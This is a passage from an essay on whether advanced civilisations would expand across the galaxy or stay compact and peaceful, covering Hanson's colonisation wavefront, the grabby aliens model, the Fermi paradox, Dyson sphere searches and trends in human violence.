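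A civilisation that wants more computing can sometimes wait instead of expanding. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that waited long enough could eventually do more computing with the mass-energy of the Earth than it could do today with that of the whole observable universe. They suggest that stay-at-home civilisations with limited goals might be common for this reason, though they warn that waiting is risky if there are expansionist neighbours. A civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible would still do better with a galaxy than with one planet, however long it waited.

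A civilisation might also gather resources because it wasn't sure what it wanted. Sandberg and colleagues note that even one with convincing reasons for its values might keep other options open in case it was wrong. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. A civilisation that stayed at home for a few billion years and then decided it should have filled the universe with happy people would have lost much of its chance to do so.

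### Plunder and empty space

Abundance also makes it easier to leave. If a trillion people shared the output of a Sun-like star equally, each would receive as much energy in two weeks as the kinetic energy of a thousand-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Some might go because they disliked their neighbours, or just to see what was there, so a city-state that wanted nobody to expand would have to stop them.

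Plunder is different because the attacker has to gain more than it loses. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that any civilisation capable of large-scale interstellar voyages must already be able to recycle most of what it needs aboard its ships, so it would gain little by attacking anyone for resources. It would also have plenty of empty space to use. Abundance makes loot less valuable without making a fight less risky, whereas settling an empty system involves no fight.

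Even a civilisation that wanted as much matter as possible would have little to gain from conquest. If one star system in a million were inhabited, a civilisation that left those systems alone would give up only about a millionth of the galaxy's resources. Slight concern for their inhabitants would be enough to protect them. Without that concern, the civilisation would probably take the empty systems first and the inhabited ones later.

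## Could a few expansionist civilisations outweigh many peaceful ones?

Even if Ćirković is right that most advanced civilisations stay compact, a single expansionist one could fill the galaxy. If 1,000 civilisations decide independently and each has a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none expands is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. Each civilisation's chance of expanding would have to be about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, for there to be a 50% chance that none expands.

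A civilisation also has to keep that probability low for as long as it lasts. If it survives for a million years and has a one-in-a-million chance of changing its mind in any century, it has about a 1% chance of doing so at some point. Groups within a civilisation may also be able to decide for themselves. If each of the 1,000 civilisations contained 1,000 groups able to launch their own ships, there would be a million decisions, and an even chance of no expansion would require a probability of about one in 1.4 million for each group.

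One expansionist civilisation could hold more territory than all the peaceful ones combined. If 999 peaceful civilisations had ten star systems each, and one expansionist civilisation had settled 1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, the expansionist one would have 99.999% of the settled systems.

Some optimists noticed the difficulty. In 1983, Sagan and the astronomer William Newman made much the same argument about self-destruction as Clarke, but added that mutual respect would have to extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual" in a surviving civilisation. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson quoted this as an example of astronomers' intuitive theories of society, which he wanted to replace with economic ones.

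### Colonists at the leading edge

Hanson imagines a wave of colonisation in which ships ("seeds") land at star systems ("oases"), where colonies grow and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony can act on its own values. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights over empty systems, so the first to arrive gets them, and that the wave travels far enough for small differences between colonists to add up.

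Suppose the colonists at the front wait long enough at each oasis to found several new colonies for every old one. Some of them could launch a little sooner or aim a little further. They would found fewer colonies, but as long as they didn't die out, their descendants would become the new front. An even hastier group could then overtake them. The process stops only when no faster strategy can sustain itself. At that point, on average, just one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to colonise another.

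In Hanson's notation, a colony that has accumulated resources *R* can deliver *G* = *R*/(*CA*) seeds to the next region, where *C* is the resources needed to build one seed and *A* is the number that must set out for one to arrive. The colonists at the front are those who advance at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1, where *x* is the distance between stops and *T* is the time from one landing to the next. A colony able to build a million seeds might therefore launch them all on a journey so dangerous that only one arrives.

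Suppose two groups both travel at half the speed of light in trips of ten light years, so each trip takes 20 years. The patient group spends 50 years at each stop and the hasty group spends 20. After 10,000 years, the patient group has gone about 1,400 light years and the hasty group 2,500, so the patient colonists arrive only at places the hasty ones have already reached.

No colonist has to plan or approve of this outcome. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up instead of building "stable long-lasting civilizations". If he is right, Banks's contented habitat dwellers would be rare near the front, whatever most people preferred when the first ships left.

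Hanson's conclusion is less secure for the space behind the front, which would eventually contain most of the colonised volume. He says the most serious gap in his analysis may be its omission of slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A second wave from the same origin travelling at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49, but that could still be a great deal of space. In a 1998 online exchange, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said a proper answer would require a model.

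A later model by Hair and Hedman has a similar complication. *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) reports that colonies filling gaps in the model's interior slow its outward expansion, though overall expansion continues even in versions with less competition. Fast-expanding colonies at the edge could therefore surround a much slower and perhaps gentler majority.

### Selection within and between civilisations

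Jim Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, generalises Hanson's idea: agents whose values favour expansion more should, other things being equal, end up with more territory and resources. Buhler considers this trivially true but is uncertain how strong the effect would be.

Selection can act within a civilisation, as colonies or factions with different values compete, and between civilisations, as each claims a different amount of space. Buhler expects much stronger selection within a civilisation, unless something fixes its values early. A small advantage compounds over generations. Suppose one colonist in 1,000 prefers speed, and such colonists start 1% more colonies per generation than the others. They would still be about one in 1,000 after two generations, but would make up about 95% of all colonists after 1,000.

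The number of generations depends on how colonists travel. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short trips, which gives evolution time to work, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for colonising the reachable universe involves few generations. As *Relativistic Colonization* summarises the plan, a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe copies itself and sends probes to every star in its galaxy. Values would have little chance to evolve on the way.

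Value lock-in would stop selection within a civilisation. If every colony holds the same values and passes them on unchanged, faster-growing colonies spread the same values as slower ones. *AGI and lock in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Selection between civilisations would continue, because those that locked in a preference for spreading would still hold more territory than those that locked in a preference for staying at home.

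Timing matters because colonists scattered over thousands of light years would be hard to bring back into agreement. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that the contest might end before anyone leaves for the stars, because one group could gain control of Earth or the Sun's energy. In its example, two groups build solar collectors in space and use the power to build more. A small head start gives the leader about five times as much energy as its rival after some 36 years.

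A single winner could ensure that all its colonists shared its values. But it might have won because it was unusually keen on power, in which case locking in its values would preserve the trait that the earlier competition had selected for.

One reader of Buhler's essay thought that selection within a civilisation would be fairly weak, because strong selection needs many diverse agents competing over a long period. The reader added that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more acquisitive than average. Buhler replied that the race for space hasn't begun. He imagines cautious colonists joining a fast expedition to make it safer, slowing it down and eventually losing their places in it. That could happen, but only if the race starts before anyone has settled the rules.

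### How much does haste gain?

Among civilisations that do expand, values may make less difference, because those with aims other than expansion can spread first and pursue those aims later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Buhler considers this a better reason to expect weak selection on values than the hope that civilisations will converge on moral truth.

The speed of light also limits how far one civilisation can outpace another. The volume a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so spreading at 50% rather than 45% of the speed of light gives it only about 1.37 times the volume. The comparison below assumes that civilisations start far apart at the same time and do not hinder one another's expansion.

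| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Volume reached, compared with the fastest |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.495 | 97% |
| 0.45 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Stays at home | Almost none |

An early start can matter more than speed. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation spreading at a fifth of the speed of light could cross it in 500,000 years. If it set out a million years before its nearest rival, it could finish before the rival launched anything. Selection therefore strongly favours civilisations that spread over those that stay home, but only weakly favours some spreading civilisations over others.

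Within a civilisation, a slight difference in speed can be decisive, because colonists from the same star compete for the same systems. Over 100,000 light years at about half the speed of light, a group that travels 1% faster arrives about 2,000 years earlier. If the first to arrive keeps the system, the slower group gets nothing there. A civilisation could avoid this by dividing up the territory before anyone leaves, if later generations respect the agreement.

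### Rivals who want to burn everything

Kind civilisations might not be able to copy everything their rivals do. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the hope that a good agent can gather resources just as a ruthless one does and differ only in how it uses them.

If every competitor would prefer a slower and less wasteful race, they all have a reason to agree to one. Carlsmith's harder case is an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake, and so has no reason to agree. It might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would accept.

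A civilisation that expanded 1% faster would gain only about 3% more volume in open space. It would be much more dangerous if it could also seize systems that others had settled. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving such agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought serious precautions would be needed if defenders in space did not have a large enough advantage.

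Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, devote resources to protecting fragile bodies, or pause to consider whether a profitable method causes suffering. One of Buhler's readers gives an extreme example, in which the only route to technological maturity involves creating beings that suffer. Civilisations that refused to do this would fall behind those that didn't care. If there are many routes, refusing that one puts a civilisation at little disadvantage.

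Selection may also favour some kinds of decency. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) includes models of how cooperation and fairness evolve when additional resources bring diminishing returns. This gives some reason to expect successful colonists to treat their partners well. But in Turchin's account, human groups learned to cooperate partly by fighting other groups, so colonists might not treat outsiders as well. Diminishing returns also do little to restrain the few colonists who want more territory anyway.

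### Could peaceful civilisations contain aggressive ones?

The argument so far assumes that nobody stops the expansionist civilisations. In Banks's galaxy, older beings reprogram stray self-copying machines before they can take over. His essay also describes a history of empires, colonisations and wars, and tens of thousands of species that might yet develop space travel, so it doesn't assume that everyone else behaves well. For an even chance that none of 10,000 independent species expanded, each species' probability of expanding would have to be about 0.007%. A galaxy like his would therefore probably need some external restraint on its species.

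Parkinson (2004), in *Thoughts on the Evolution of Consciousness*, describes how less aggressive species could contain "galaxy conquering" ones without faster-than-light ships. They communicate by radio, which travels faster than any invasion fleet, so they can stop the conquerors early. Ćirković mentions this idea as a way for efficient city-states to contain would-be empire-builders.

A radio warning is more useful the slower the invading ships are. Suppose a fleet sets out for a planet 100 light years away, and someone near the launch site radios a warning as it leaves. If the fleet travels at a tenth of the speed of light, the warning arrives 900 years before the ships. At half the speed of light, the planet has 100 years to prepare, and at 99% it has about one.

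Even after a warning, help might arrive too late to stop the fleet's owners. Suppose the nearest civilisation strong enough to intervene is 500 light years away and has ships that travel at half the speed of light. The news takes 500 years to reach it, and its ships take another 1,000 to arrive. In those 1,500 years, an expansionist species spreading at a tenth of the speed of light could reach everything within 150 light years, which is about 57,000 stars at the density near the Sun. A city-state with the resources of one star might then be badly outmatched.

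To contain an expansionist civilisation, peaceful ones would therefore have to arrive early and spread widely. Outposts 100 light years apart would shorten the delay before they could respond, but covering a galactic disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick would take about eight million of them. These outposts might be small machines that leave almost every star untouched. But building the network would still be a form of expansion, and it would come too late if the first starfaring civilisation was aggressive.

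The guardians also have to coordinate. They must agree on what counts as dangerous, and each might prefer to leave the risk and effort to someone else. One willing civilisation could be enough if it were powerful and widespread, and there could easily be one among 1,000. But the guardians must succeed every time. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each attempted expansion, the chance that none escapes is about 90% after ten attempts, but only about 0.004% after 1,000. Expansionists therefore have the same advantage as Banks's rebels, who need to win only once against the states that rule them.

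Containment might also become conquest. Altering a mindless machine's software harms nobody, but confining a people to their planet is what the Overlords do to humanity. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, but he worries that enforcing them could bring tyranny or stagnation. He compares such control to Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A milder policy would defend only inhabited systems and let anyone settle empty ones. It would still restrain conquest, and it would need guards at far fewer stars.

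### How independent are civilisations?

The chance of 0.00004 comes from treating each civilisation's decision as independent. Expecting at least one to expand also depends on there being many civilisations. With ten instead of 1,000, the chance that none expands is about 90%. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) discusses the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of expecting many independently evolved civilisations all to agree.

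Expecting every civilisation to stay at home is not a fallacy if they have a common reason to do so. Interstellar travel might be much harder than it looks, or Banks might be right that life in space produces the same kind of society whatever its origins. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common cause keeps every civilisation at home, and that otherwise each of 1,000 civilisations has an independent 1% chance of expanding. The chance that none expands is then about 50%. But the common cause has to work almost perfectly. If it left each civilisation with a 0.1% chance of expanding, the chance that none expands would fall to about 18%.

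Sergey Popov proposed a reason in 2026 why thousands of civilisations might all stay at home, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He argues that civilisations will delegate their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in expanding for prestige or romance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge could sensibly send out cheap probes as a backup, and a small minority of civilisations with such AIs would be enough to seed a large region over millions of years.

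This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would expand, but it gives much less support to Hanson's wildfire, in which colonists strip the galaxy in a hurry. On this argument, probes would copy themselves slowly, under strict controls, and avoid disturbing living worlds. They would leave archives and observatories across the galaxy.

Ćirković calls Hanson's scenario "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism", and he expects civilisations that foresee it to choose another path early. A civilisation with that foresight could bind its own colonists before they leave, but it can't bind other civilisations. Ćirković doubts that catastrophes explain the absence of visible empires, because the galaxy has so many habitable sites that some civilisations might escape. The same objection applies to his city-states, because some civilisations might choose to expand instead.

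Civilisations could also push one another to expand. One that saw a rival spreading might settle nearby systems out of fear, even if it would have preferred to stay at home. A kind civilisation that anticipated this could move first and fill the galaxy peacefully, settling only empty systems and protecting the inhabited ones.

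## What does the absence of visible galactic empires show?

A civilisation that had spread across the galaxy, whether by conquest or by settling empty systems, should be easy to detect. Even probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. Yet nobody has found any trace of one. Astronomers call this mismatch the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked over lunch where everybody was.

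Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded that ours is probably the only civilisation that has ever existed in the galaxy. As Kipping (2026) summarises their argument in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, self-copying probes would have reached us by now if anyone in the galaxy had launched them, so nobody has.

Other writers interpret the absence of visible empires as a sign of restraint. Centauri Dreams reports a 2024 calculation by Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and his colleagues that 30 billion people with a high standard of living would need far less energy than their planet receives as sunlight. Kopparapu suggests that civilisations "may not feel compelled to expand all over the galaxy". That is plausible if civilisations expand only to meet their needs, but some may want more than they need.

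### Ćirković's inference

Ćirković treats the absence of visible galactic empires as evidence for his compact, efficient city-states. He cites an estimate that the Milky Way's Earth-like planets are, at the median, 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If life elsewhere develops at about the same pace, a typical civilisation is that much older than ours, so there must be a reason we don't see the older ones. One possible reason is efficiency. Street lamps that shine upwards make a city visible from space, but they waste electricity, and a civilisation that used every photon would be almost invisible.

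The obvious rival explanation is that intelligent life is rare. Ćirković finds this harder to believe when it has to account for other galaxies as well as our own. A civilisation that rebuilt an entire galaxy would be visible from neighbouring galaxies, so rarity would have to explain why about 100 billion galaxies look untouched, and he considers that explanation a "great leap of scepticism".

The chance of intelligent life arising on a planet is uncertain by many powers of ten. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that this uncertainty is enough to make it plausible that we are alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

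Ćirković concedes that the astronomical argument is "not conclusive in itself" and that it gives his city-states only "weak probabilistic support". In his conclusion he goes further and says the best explanation for the missing empires is that few paths of development lead to one.

### Four explanations for an empty sky

A simple calculation shows why the support is weak. Suppose we give four hypotheses equal starting probability. An empty sky is certain under three of them, but has only a 1% chance under the fourth, that visible empires are common. To update, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of an empty sky if it were true, then divide by the sum of the four results.

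| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of an empty sky | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are common but stay at home | 25% | 100% | 33.2% |
| Civilisations are rare | 25% | 100% | 33.2% |
| Civilisations expand invisibly | 25% | 100% | 33.2% |
| Civilisations are common and expand visibly | 25% | 1% | 0.3% |

The absence of visible galactic empires is strong evidence that such empires are not common, but it doesn't show whether advanced civilisations are rare or refrain from building them. Either would explain the absence equally well, so anyone who thought rarity eight times as likely as restraint before considering this evidence should still think so afterwards.

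The more strongly we expected visible empires, the more silence raises the probability of restraint. Someone who gave visible empires a 90% probability, and divided the rest equally among the other explanations, would raise the probability of restraint from about 3% to 31%, but would raise the probability of rarity by exactly as much.

The table also favours restraint too much, because restraint guarantees an empty sky only if every civilisation stays at home. If there were 1,000 civilisations, each with an independent 0.1% chance of expanding visibly, the chance of an empty sky would be 37%. The probability of restraint would then be about 15%, with rarity and invisible expansion at 42% each. In that case, an empty sky is evidence for rarity over restraint.

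### The grabby aliens model

The 1% figure for visible empires is also questionable. If empires take over every habitable planet they reach, a species like ours could not evolve inside one, so we would find ourselves in an empty region no matter how common empires were elsewhere.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues built a model around this selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their "grabby" civilisations spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, prevent civilisations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model doesn't cover why they spread or whether they are cruel. When two meet, they might fight or settle on a peaceful border.

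The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilisations appear, how steeply their chance of appearing rises with time, and how fast they expand.

The steepness comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's idea that evolution had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* steps, the chance of completing them all by time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

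Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from gaps in Earth's history. If a planet completes *n* hard steps within a window of 5.4 billion years, the steps should divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12 steps. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about four. They take six as their middle estimate, although two gaps on one planet are weak evidence.

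About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. If their planets can support life, life there has far more time to complete the hard steps, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after today. Grabby aliens would explain why we are so early. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves without seeing aliens must do so before then.

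The paper estimates how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our date as a typical one for their origin, and how fast they spread from the fact that we don't see any. Suppose a civilisation starts to spread from a billion light years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, its ships would arrive nine billion years after the light from the start of its expansion, leaving plenty of time to see it coming. At 90% of the speed of light, the gap would be only about 110 million years. Fast expanders are therefore hard to see before they arrive, because most of those close enough for us to see would already have reached us. The model strongly disfavours speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

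With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

### What the model implies about quiet civilisations

Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation quiet if it doesn't expand fast, doesn't last long or doesn't visibly change its surroundings. They assume grabby civilisations start out quiet, so the number of quiet civilisations depends on how often quiet ones turn grabby.

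| To expect one other quiet civilisation | Quiet civilisations needed for each grabby one |
|---|---|
| Active somewhere we could in principle see | More than 1,000 |
| At any time in our galaxy's history | More than 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | More than 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Anyone who hopes that the galaxy has been home to even one other peaceful civilisation must therefore believe that fewer than about one in 10,000 turns grabby. When one of the authors ran a Twitter poll about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied about a 40% chance that humanity would turn grabby.

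Even if civilisations very rarely become grabby, that wouldn't show that they outgrow expansion. Hanson and colleagues point out that many of the ways to avoid becoming grabby involve being unable to expand, because of extinction or some severe and permanent limit. We can't tell from the absence of visible empires whether civilisations died out or were content not to expand.

### Is the model right?

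The hard steps are the most disputed part of the model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges them by looking at how life and Earth's surface changed together over time. It proposes that beings like humans were a more predictable outcome than Carter thought, though it doesn't claim to refute him. If there were few or no hard steps, the date when humans appeared needs much less explaining.

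The puzzle is also smaller if planets around small, long-lived stars are poor places for life. Violent flares may hit these planets, or one side may always face the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that advanced life might arise in many ways, including on ocean worlds, where most of these problems would matter little. By their own figures, if there are six hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, we could be only around the earliest tenth of civilisations, which would not be very surprising. But that is the least surprising case, and under their other assumptions about when stars form and which ones suit life, we would be even earlier.

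Moore (2022), reviewing the paper for Centauri Dreams, thinks it improves on explanations that require all aliens to behave alike. One of his readers objected that its expansionists seem "almost Victorian". Another rightly replied that the model requires only a few such civilisations. We still can't tell from the model, though, whether "a few" means one in ten or one in a trillion.

Kipping leaves out the hard steps. In his simpler model, self-spreading machines appear at a constant rate per galaxy and make every galaxy they reach unfit for observers like us. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced them. If they travel near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. If every galaxy had produced 1,000 civilisations,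 the slower machines would have filled half the universe unless fewer than about one civilisation in a billion had released them. This is a severe test of the idea that civilisations are common and almost all are restrained.

It is less clear what we can infer from our own existence about how much of the universe machines have filled. Kipping considers weighting possible universes by how many observers like us they contain. If civilisations and machines become more common together, observers are scarce both when there are few machines and when machines leave little room for them, and are most numerous when machines have filled about 63% of the universe. But Kipping notes that there is no settled theory of how to reason from one's own existence. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) also points out that a mostly filled universe with an empty patch around us is in tension with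 the cosmological principle, the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales.

Still, the selection effect makes the earlier table less decisive. If fast, visible empires would give observers like us a 50% chance of seeing an empty sky, rather than 1%, the probability of such empires falls only from 25% to about 14%, and the probability of restraint rises only to about 29%.

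### Could somebody be hiding?

A civilisation might also spread everywhere without changing anything we can see. It could station small machines in each star system, let life develop, and step in only when a young species threatened to become a rival. It might stay out of sight because it fears enemies, because it wants to study newcomers undisturbed, or because a thinly spread civilisation finds it easier to stay united.

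One defiant faction could reveal a hidden civilisation by building something enormous, but it might not get far if the majority already had machines in every system. The first civilisation to spread could also make later ones hide too. Still, capturing most of a star's energy produces a visible glow, so a hidden civilisation has to manage with less, and rivals that don't hide might outpace it. How much this matters depends on whether the fastest probes need that much energy.

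More people would also be in our position under hidden rulers than under grabby ones, because only hidden rulers let young civilisations arise. Some ways of reasoning from our own existence therefore favour hidden rulers, though the disagreement Kipping describes applies here too.

Hidden rulers, if they exist, aren't necessarily kind. A power might watch a species for millions of years and then prevent it from becoming an equal. It would resemble the Overlords, except that it wouldn't announce itself. Its subjects couldn't tell whether it was protecting or confining them until it acted.

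The quiet expansion that *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* describes, which includes backups of life and knowledge, is less sinister and would need very little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of sunlight near Earth delivers in nine hours. A civilisation could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

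*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* argues that because such probes would be so cheap and useful, their absence from the Solar System suggests that no old, stable civilisation with the necessary industry ever arose within reach. The explanation is again rarity. But nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to support that conclusion, because a dormant ten-kilogram object among the asteroids would be far too faint for today's surveys to detect.

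### What have searches covered?

Searches for alien engineering mostly look for waste heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation might surround its star with structures to collect its light. These structures, now called Dyson spheres, would warm up and glow in the infrared. A civilisation that uses the whole output of a star is Type II on the Kardashev scale, and one that uses the output of a galaxy is Type III.

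The best recent search for Dyson spheres examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven candidates, all small red stars with unexplained infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these and three more. The stars looked ordinary, and the spectra the team obtained showed no sign that they were young, as stars with dusty discs usually are, so the infrared light still had no clear explanation.

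Most of the candidates now appear to have been misidentified. The infrared survey's images are so blurred that light from a dusty galaxy far behind a star can seem to come from the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light came from the stars' positions. Radio observations had already shown that one candidate was a background galaxy. Of the other nine, two showed significant contamination and five weaker signs of it. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious problem.

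The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star and no sign of extra infrared from the stars themselves. D had passed the earlier check, so there is little reason for excitement that candidate I passed it too. Zackrisson and colleagues think background galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

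The search covered five million stars, about 0.005% of the galaxy's total, and could miss a structure that captured a small share of its star's light. We can conclude from it that large Dyson spheres are rare nearby, but we learn very little about civilisations that build on a smaller scale.

Searches of other galaxies cover more space in less detail. The 2026 instalment of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* describes an earlier search of about 100,000 infrared sources. Its limits were loose because dusty galaxies can produce a similar glow, and those limits apply only to civilisations that block at least 50–80% of a galaxy's starlight. Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies and concluded that Type III civilisations effectively don't exist, but his search could detect only galaxies that a civilisation had completely cloaked at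 very low temperatures.

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives a rule for interpreting such null results. If a search of *N* galaxies would have detected a certain kind of civilisation and finds none, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*N* of galaxies contain one. For three million galaxies, that is one in a million. The rule covers only civilisations that the search could detect, and one that enclosed ten billion stars in a galaxy like ours could still fall below the limits of these surveys.

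Radio searches have a similar weakness. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies, but unless a transmitter aimed a narrow beam at us, it would have needed about 10²² watts to be detected, some 500 million times humanity's present energy use. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies hosts radio broadcasts on the Type III scale.

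None of these searches would detect Banks's Culture, because its ring-shaped Orbitals would block and re-emit a negligible fraction of their stars' light. Astronomers have good evidence against civilisations that rebuild whole galaxies, but almost none about whether any live on a few hundred Orbitals.

### What would kindness look like from here?

An invisible civilisation might be frightened rather than kind. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that intelligent species may keep quiet because they worry about who is listening. He also considers whether species that advertise themselves tend to be wiped out, in which case the survivors would be discreet and the silence would be a sign of danger.

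Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule would greatly reduce a civilisation's chances of making contact, and might partly explain why we have seen no sign of others. From a thousand light years away, we could not tell whether a planet's people stayed at home because they were content or because their rulers forbade space travel.

To favour kindness over these alternatives, we would need to see something that a kind civilisation would probably do and the others probably would not. Finding simple life on many planets wouldn't be enough, because it would make rarity less likely but also make it more likely that civilisations destroy themselves.

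A better sign would be a powerful civilisation that left living worlds alone. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for long circular arcs in the sky, where space that aliens have subtly altered meets space they haven't. Suppose astronomers found an altered region whose inhabitants had dismantled the asteroids around 90% of the stars but touched none of the five systems with a living planet. If the inhabitants had paid no attention to life, the chance of their sparing all five would be 0.1 to the power five, or one in 100,000.

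That would be strong evidence that the builders treated living worlds differently, but they might have avoided those worlds for fear of infection. It would be more telling if they had spent resources protecting them, for instance by diverting dangerous comets, although scientists might do the same to preserve an experiment. Kindness to people would be harder to detect, because we would need to know what they wanted and whether they were free to refuse.

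## Have human values become kinder as technology has grown?

Nobody has observed a civilisation on another planet, so all the evidence about how values change as technology grows comes from Earth. Humans went from the first farms to spacecraft in roughly 10,000 years, and researchers have tried to measure how violence, conquest and moral attitudes changed over that time. These don't necessarily improve together. A government might stop invading its neighbours because wars have become too dangerous, and people can grow more tolerant of one another while treating animals worse.

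### Violent deaths

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for improvement in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He reports that the homicide rate in western Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Judging from skeletons, violence caused an average of about 15% of deaths at the prehistoric sites he lists, compared with about 3% of deaths worldwide in the twentieth century, including those from genocides and man-made famines. He credits governments that keep order, along with trade, literacy and better reasoning, so on his account technology helps mostly indirectly.

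The homicide figures are the most reliable evidence here because they draw on centuries of court and coroners' records. The prehistoric figures are less reliable, and the anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list of prehistoric cases consists largely of unusually violent ones.

A handful of enormous wars account for most war deaths, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence that humanity has become more peaceful. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states. He found that the relative calm since 1945 could be due to chance, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could statistically rule that out. If a war on the scale of the two world wars had a constant 1% chance of starting each year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still be 44%.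 In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) cites an analysis by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who found that wars aren't getting less deadly and that the rate at which they start hasn't steadily declined over the long run.

According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, governments fought in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as the year before, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) puts deaths from organised violence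 in 2024 at 187,000, so the toll rose by about 31% in a year.

Yet 244,600 deaths in 2025, in a population of about 8.2 billion, is 3 per 100,000 people. The Second World War directly killed roughly 50 million people in six years, when the population was about 2.3 billion, or about 360 per 100,000 a year. So although 2025 had more conflicts than any other year since 1946, the average person was far safer than in the early 1940s. The evidence for a decline is strongest for killings within societies, where Turchin would expect it, and weakest for wars between societies.

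### The decline of conquest

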